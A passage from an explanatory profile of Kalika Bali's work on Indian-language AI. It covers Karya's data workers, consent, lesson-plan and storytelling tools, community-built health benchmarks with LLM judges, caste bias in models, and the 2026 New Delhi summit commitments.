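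The larger figure appears to come from an hourly rate. TIME reported that Karya paid at least $5 an hour, around 20 times the Indian minimum wage, which implies a minimum wage of about 25 cents an hour. The Star's *Google and Microsoft bet on 27-year-old Stanford alum to make AI work* (2023) says "as much as" 20 times, which makes that figure a maximum.

The choice of baseline explains some of the conflict, because $5 is a smaller multiple of the minimum wage in a state where that wage is higher, but it can't explain all of it. Bali may have meant the lowest rate for the simplest tasks and Karya its usual rate for language data, but TIME's "at least" makes that less likely.

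Karya's website now gives totals instead of an hourly rate. By July 2026 it had paid $4.42 million in wages in India and signed up more than 200,000 workers, an average of about $22 each. That average includes people who signed up and did very little, but it shows that even a generous hourly rate adds little to a person's income if there are few hours of work. Karya says continuous work, not education, distinguishes its top earners from the rest. TIME reported that in 2023 Karya capped each worker's earnings at $1,500, roughly India's average annual income, and then gave the place to someone else. That limit no longer seems to apply, since the website features a worker who has earned $2,762.

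Workers can also earn from data they have already produced. In 2022 Bali said the team was still considering royalties, and doubted that they could work for a small research collection. TIME reported in 2023 that Karya paid workers again whenever a company licensed their data. Bali confirmed this in 2024 but did not say how much the workers got.

Bali has found that people in small communities often record out of pride in their language, not only for pay, and that villagers are much keener than students at top engineering colleges.

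### Women who hide their work

Bali and her colleagues expected Karya to suit women whose families would not let them go out to work, or who were not comfortable doing so, because they could work at home, on a phone, whenever they liked. Varanasi, Siddarth and colleagues, including Seshadri and Bali, tested that idea in *Feeling Proud, Feeling Embarrassed* (2022), a qualitative study of low-income women in India who used a crowd work platform.

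Many women had no private space at home and could start only when the housework was done. Bali told Stanford that she and her colleagues had interviewed women who worked in the bathroom, or on the roof at night while everyone slept. Many had not told their families. Those who did faced reactions from anger to mockery, and relatives teased one woman for having "become a earner". The work strained the women's health and emotions, but it also made them more confident and independent. One woman had always heard that her dialect was low-class, but being paid to record it convinced her that it was fine.

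A qualitative study like this can show what women put up with, but not how common it is. By contrast, both male and female workers in *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) saw crowd work as gender-neutral. This suggests the difficulties women face in India come more from the household than from the tasks.

Bali thinks technologists can still help. She suggested privacy features for women who need to hide the work from their families, and forums and support groups where they could discuss tasks and help one another.

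Flexible work at home can still make a large difference to whether women take paid jobs. J-PAL's *Improving Female Labor Force Participation through Flexible, Internet-mediated Gig Work in India* describes a randomised trial in and around Kolkata that used Karya. Before the trial, 69% of the women had never worked for pay, and only 36% said they had the final say over taking a paid job. According to Karya's summary, which gives the sample as 1,670 households, take-up tripled when the work was flexible and home-based. The trial measured whether women took the jobs, and the interviews help to explain the difficulties that doing so caused some of them.

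### Consent without understanding

Another project recorded women speaking Odia, the main language of the eastern state of Odisha. The team told the women that phones had voice assistants and that their recordings would help build one for Odia. Bali considers that a simple and fairly accurate description. Most of the women thought it meant that the assistant would speak in their own voices, telling callers about their language, state and culture.

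So they had not agreed to what the team was actually doing. Their mistake was reasonable, because some recordings do give a machine its voice. Munda's were for that purpose, and she read sentences into an app just as workers do when their recordings only train a system to recognise speech. Informed consent therefore requires more than a true explanation and a "yes". It would be safer to ask workers to describe in their own words what will happen to their recordings, and to correct any misunderstanding before they start. Bali herself concludes that "explainable AI", which usually means explaining a system's decisions, should also include explaining the technology to the people who supply its data.

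Karya and the Aapti Institute have since developed a code of conduct for such work that covers informed consent, fair pay and workers' complaints, according to Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025).

### Gender bias in Indian languages

In 2024 Bali said she was very involved in a project with Karya on gender bias in data for Indian languages. She argued that researchers' understanding of such bias comes from a Western perspective and from languages like English, and does not apply well to Indian languages. The team therefore had to start by asking what gender bias is and how to collect data on it.

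Grammar is one reason for the poor fit. A common English test gives a model a sentence about a doctor and checks whether it continues with "he" or "she". The test doesn't work in Hindi, which uses the same pronoun, *vah*, for both. Hindi often marks gender on the verb instead. "I am going" is *main ja raha hoon* if a man says it and *main ja rahi hoon* if a woman does, so a program translating from English has to guess the speaker's gender. Bengali doesn't mark gender on pronouns or verbs.

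In Karya's field studies for *Akal Badi ya Bias*, a paper on Hindi, rural and low-income women also differed over what counts as bias. A definition written elsewhere could therefore miss what they object to.

The project Bali described appears to be Sanmati, which the Gates Foundation funds, although Karya's report does not name her. Karya worked with 20,000 low-income women in eight states to identify gender bias in Hindi, Marathi, Bhojpuri, Malayalam, Telugu and Bengali. They produced more than 15,000 sentences, and Karya now has a benchmark, ALIGN, for gender bias in six Indian languages.

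## What has she worked on and argued since large language models arrived?

When OpenAI's GPT models came out, Bali and several colleagues at the Bengaluru lab met to work out what they could now build. They had spent years on separate projects for particular languages and groups, and they wanted to apply that experience more widely. This led to Project VeLLM, which stands for "universal empowerment with large language models" and is also the Tamil word for jaggery, an unrefined sugar.

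Bali described VeLLM to Microsoft Research in 2024 as a stack of layers. A general model such as GPT is at the bottom, shared tools in the middle adapt its output to a language or a subject, and applications for particular users are on top. Microsoft Research's *Project VeLLM* page now marks the project as concluded, although Bali's profile still lists it as current.

### Lesson plans

The first application was Shiksha, which writes lesson plans. The team chose to help teachers instead of pupils because one teacher reaches thousands of pupils over a career. It interviewed more than a hundred teachers and found that writing a lesson plan for every class was a major burden. In April 2024 Bali said Shiksha produced a complete plan in under seven minutes.

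A much larger trial came later, but Bali did not co-author the paper. In *Shiksha Copilot*, Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues (2025) followed 1,043 government school teachers in the state of Karnataka from December 2024 to March 2025. The system looked up relevant textbook passages and gave them to GPT-4o, which drafted a lesson plan in English. Experienced educators corrected the draft. A smaller model translated it into Kannada, the state's main language, and other educators corrected the translation. Teachers then adapted the plan for their classes.

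The educators changed 4.1% of the English sections they reviewed, mostly to fix formatting, and 94.4% of the Kannada sections, nearly always because of the language. The Kannada figure comes from only 26 plans, compared with 965 in English. The translation model had written "glasses" for "mirrors" and mixed languages, as in *oxygen cakra* for "oxygen cycle". These educators wanted the textbook's terms, although Bali's earlier experiment had found that people may like a chatbot that mixes languages. After the corrections, teachers rated 81% of Kannada plans "very good", compared with 87% of English ones, so human editing had closed most of the gap.

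The 406 teachers who answered surveys before and after the trial reported saving an average of about two hours a week on planning. The trial had no comparison group. Much of the time saved was on paperwork, since officials require written plans in a set format. Dennison and colleagues did not measure whether pupils learned more.

### Kahani

Kahani began when Bali's colleague Sameer Segal tried to make stories for his daughter with generative AI. The text was usually fine, but the pictures had problems. If he set *Frozen* in Kerala, Bali said, he got beaches and coconut trees, but also a blond princess in a gown.

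*Kahani* (Hamna, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2024), a paper Bali co-wrote, describes a tool that spells out cultural details before generating images. In one test story, a girl called Preeti explores a market in Dalhousie. GPT-4 Turbo first identified Dalhousie as a hill station in the Himalayan state of Himachal Pradesh, then wrote the story, described each character, and planned four scenes with details such as local caps and signs in Hindi and English. Finally, it turned each scene into instructions for an image model, Stable Diffusion XL. It replaced names and local words with visual descriptions, so "Preeti" became a ten-year-old girl in a red woollen sweater.

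Eighteen parents and teachers from different parts of India each compared two pairs of stories. In each pair, one story came from Kahani and the other from ChatGPT with the image model DALL-E 3. The participants did not know which tool had made which story. Kahani scored as well as or better than ChatGPT in 27 of the 36 comparisons. The team does not say how many of those 27 were ties.

The scores look low because the team multiplied five ratings together. A story with 4 out of 5 on all five gets only 33 out of 100. Kahani averaged 30 to ChatGPT's 21 on a story about a train journey, but only 19 to 17 on Preeti's. Participants found no clear difference in plot, and some thought ChatGPT's stories were easier to read.

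The team had told ChatGPT how long and how simple the story should be but had not asked for cultural detail, whereas Kahani's instructions include requests for it at almost every stage. ChatGPT might have done better if asked. For text, at least, the result suggests that GPT-4 could already produce a good deal of detail about India but needed prompting to do so. Images were harder. Bali said an image model did not recognise a *nazar battu*, a mask that people hang on a new house to keep off the evil eye.

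The team has published Kahani's code. Its models are now old, but the method works with newer ones.

### From building to testing

Bali complained to Stanford in 2022 about researchers who pursue a one- or two-point gain on a benchmark without asking whether it changes anything for users. Much of her work since then has been on how to test models.

She co-wrote MEGA (2023), a benchmark of 16 datasets in about 70 languages, which showed large gaps between English and low-resource languages. Sunayana Sitaram led the project, according to Microsoft Research. Bali is not an author of the next big project, *PARIKSHA* (2024), in which Watts, Gumma and colleagues collected 90,000 human evaluations of 29 models in ten Indian languages.

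Both projects left open who should decide what to ask the models. For Samiksha, health organisations and paid workers in India helped decide. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues presented Samiksha in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2026) at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. Bali is the seventh of the paper's eight authors and Sitaram is the last.

The paper credits three partners. The Collective Intelligence Project, which works to involve the public in AI governance, conceived the community-centred design. Karya recruited the participants and ran all the data collection. Microsoft Research India advised on how to design and run the evaluation.

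### One question about dengue

One of the questions, written in Kannada, comes from someone who has caught dengue from a mosquito. Some people say that eating papaya leaves will help, and the writer wants to know if that is true. This is how such a question moved through the study, which ran from June to August 2025:

1. Researchers interviewed five civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which had already launched chatbots. From their accounts of what people ask, the researchers drew up eight themes, such as infectious disease and maternal health, and wrote sample questions for each.
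2. Fifteen workers, five for each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, wrote questions they might put to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. They earned 10 rupees per question and produced 810.
3. Three models answered every question: Sarvam-M from India, Qwen3 from China and Llama 3.1 from the United States.
4. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They could choose "yes", "somewhat" or "no", and they recorded a voice note to explain each choice. They also compared answers two at a time.
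5. Two LLM judges, language models that score answers in place of people, did the same. These were GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, which was therefore also marking its own work.

The paper reports only combined scores, so readers can't tell which models answered the question about papaya leaves correctly. Hamna and colleagues suspect that a sample question about why pregnant women should avoid mango and jackfruit prompted a worker to write about papaya leaves. Another sample question, about snakebite, led to several questions about rat bites.

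The workers were also standing in for the poorer and older patients whom health charities serve. They were 19 to 36 years old, all but one had gone to university, and all used chatbots regularly, though they could draw on their families' experience.

### When people and LLM judges disagree

People preferred Qwen3's answers overall, while GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated Sarvam-M's highest. Sarvam-M, also used as a judge, rated Qwen3's answers above its own. Both people and the model judges rated Llama 3.1 the weakest.

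The judges and the human raters hardly agreed on individual answers. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means one doesn't help predict the other. Each judge's correlation with the human raters was about 0.13, so its scores accounted for less than 2% of the variation in theirs. The two judges' correlation with each other was about 0.40, which corresponds to 16%. Sarvam-M's correlation with the human raters on helpfulness was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

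Hamna and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can't replace people here. They say that people marked answers down for missing information and subtle errors that the judges overlooked. That is plausible, but the correlations alone don't prove it. The judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, and scores that barely vary can't track human scores very closely. The paper also doesn't report how well two people agreed on the same answer, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the judges and how much from ordinary human disagreement.

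For the comparisons of paired answers, the researchers told the LLM judges to consider accuracy, completeness and safety, but told people only to pick the answer they preferred. Some of the disagreement between the LLM judges and people may reflect these different instructions.

A more serious weakness is that the raters were not medical experts. They used general knowledge to judge whether an answer *seemed* accurate, and they told the team they found this hard. They also had no reference answers to check against. Hamna and colleagues say this is partly because good reference answers take a lot of expert time, which makes the method hard to scale up. They add that many of the questions have no single right answer, so a reference answer could bring back the institutional bias the project was meant to avoid.

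The second reason applies better to some questions than to others. One worker asked how to plan meals for a household in which everyone likes different food, and the family is the best judge of that answer. But for the dengue question, a doctor could say what the evidence on papaya leaves shows and which symptoms need urgent care. Users could rate a wrong answer highly if it was fluent and reassuring. The study is therefore better evidence of what users like than of which chatbot is safe, and the team recommends that experts judge accuracy and safety by separate criteria.

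The test also left out some of the health organisations' advice. They wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details and to consider the user's family and social situation, but the test allowed only one reply per question, and none of its four criteria mentions culture.

For larger tests, the team suggests using LLM judges for the first sorting and people for the most important or risky cases.

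### The larger Samiksha

The CHI paper describes a pilot, and its correlations apply only to that pilot. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports a later, much larger exercise under the same name, with more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and six domains, and over 100,000 human evaluations.

In the larger exercise, unlike in the pilot, experts reviewed a sample of the ratings. The organisation says the experts' judgments matched the community raters', but gives no figure for how often.

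It illustrates the aim with the example of a woman who asks, in a mixture of Hindi and English, how to stay safe from a husband who hits her. She doesn't want him to go to jail. A chatbot replies in English with a section of the domestic violence law. That reply is legally correct, but a better one would use her mixture of languages and offer a confidential helpline or explain that a protection order is different from sending him to prison.

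### Power, rules and "colonialism"

In May 2022, Bali worried that LLMs had put development beyond small communities' means, but she was optimistic that the models could help solve the technical problem for small languages. She did not think the companies building them meant to be unfair, and hoped that more discussion would make the companies aware of the effects. She also wanted researchers to shrink the models, because even a good Hindi model was no use to her in the field if it would not run on a small device.

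In April 2024 she called generative AI a very powerful tool over which humans "must always have the agency". She said society needed regulation and shared norms for using it, as it had developed for the internet, and gave the example that nobody thinks deepfakes are good. She did not propose any particular rule. Her example is of limited help, since people can agree that deepfakes are bad and still disagree about who should stop them.

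At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Bali said that designing AI for powerful regions and imposing it on everyone else was "a new form of colonialism", according to Outlook Business' *In India, Caste Not Race Is the Primary Social Reality* (2026). She said the problem was not limited to the Global South and called for tests that work across cultures. She also said that most people who build these models come from similar backgrounds and treat their own norms as universal, though she admitted she was assuming this.

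None of these interviews or remarks includes a statement by Bali on catastrophic risk from AI.

### Do Western models overlook caste?

Bali's main example at the summit was caste, the hereditary ranking that still affects work, marriage and status in India. She said that, as an Indian, she was more concerned with caste than with race, but that most Western models had "little understanding of caste dynamics". She was last author on an earlier paper with Seth, Choudhury and colleagues, *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), which audited GPT-4 Turbo for caste and religious bias because most previous research had looked at identities such as race and gender.

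There is good evidence that AI models reproduce caste bias. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 often answered "Dalit", the name for castes at the bottom of the hierarchy, when asked to complete a sentence about who cleans sewage. It overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin", the caste at the top, when asked who is clever. A 2025 MIT Technology Review investigation, excerpted by The Living Library, had already found caste bias in GPT-5 and in OpenAI's video generator Sora. GPT-5 chose the stereotype in about three-quarters of 105 sentences, according to La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *India ChatGPT perpetua i pregiudizi di casta*.

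A stricter test uses questions that can't be answered from the passage provided. Suppose a passage mentions a Pandit, a title associated with Brahmins, and a Chamar, from a Dalit community, but includes nothing about their intelligence. If a model is asked which of them is intelligent, the only correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that keeps choosing the Pandit gets a score above zero.

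*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) gave eleven models questions of this type that hinted at a person's caste without naming it. Models that anyone can download averaged 0.60, their worst result for any social group. Two closed models, Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.23) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.15), did much better. When the passage did contain the answer, the scores for caste fell to 0.14 or less.

These results support Bali's concern but not quite her explanation. A model that links Dalits with sewage has learned a good deal about caste from its training text, but it lacks training not to apply the stereotype. "Overlook" better describes the developers and the standard English bias tests that leave caste out.

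*AMBEDKAR* (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was also strongly skewed towards dominant castes. The one direct comparison that includes an Indian model can't settle whether Indian models handle caste better than Western ones. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of tests from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, gave each of five models only five questions on social bias. Google's Gemma 2 got all five right, India's Sarvam-M and DeepSeek-R1 got three, and Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 got two. If all the models were equally biased, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between five and two about one time in six. The bias test also covers a dozen categories besides caste, and the paper gives no separate score for caste.

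### The New Delhi commitments

The summit also produced the non-binding New Delhi Frontier Model Voluntary Commitments, under which AI companies would test their models in multiple languages. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) credit the commitments to years of work by language researchers, campaigners and academics, without singling out Bali. They cite Samiksha as an example of how to involve local experts, and Sitaram's 2026 audit as evidence that current multilingual tests are inadequate.

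They also fear that companies could treat the commitment as a formality and meet it with translated questions. A health test translated from English might hardly mention tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most Western countries. Bhatia and colleagues therefore want independent researchers to run their own tests, and they want companies to publish their results and tell the communities that helped them what has improved.
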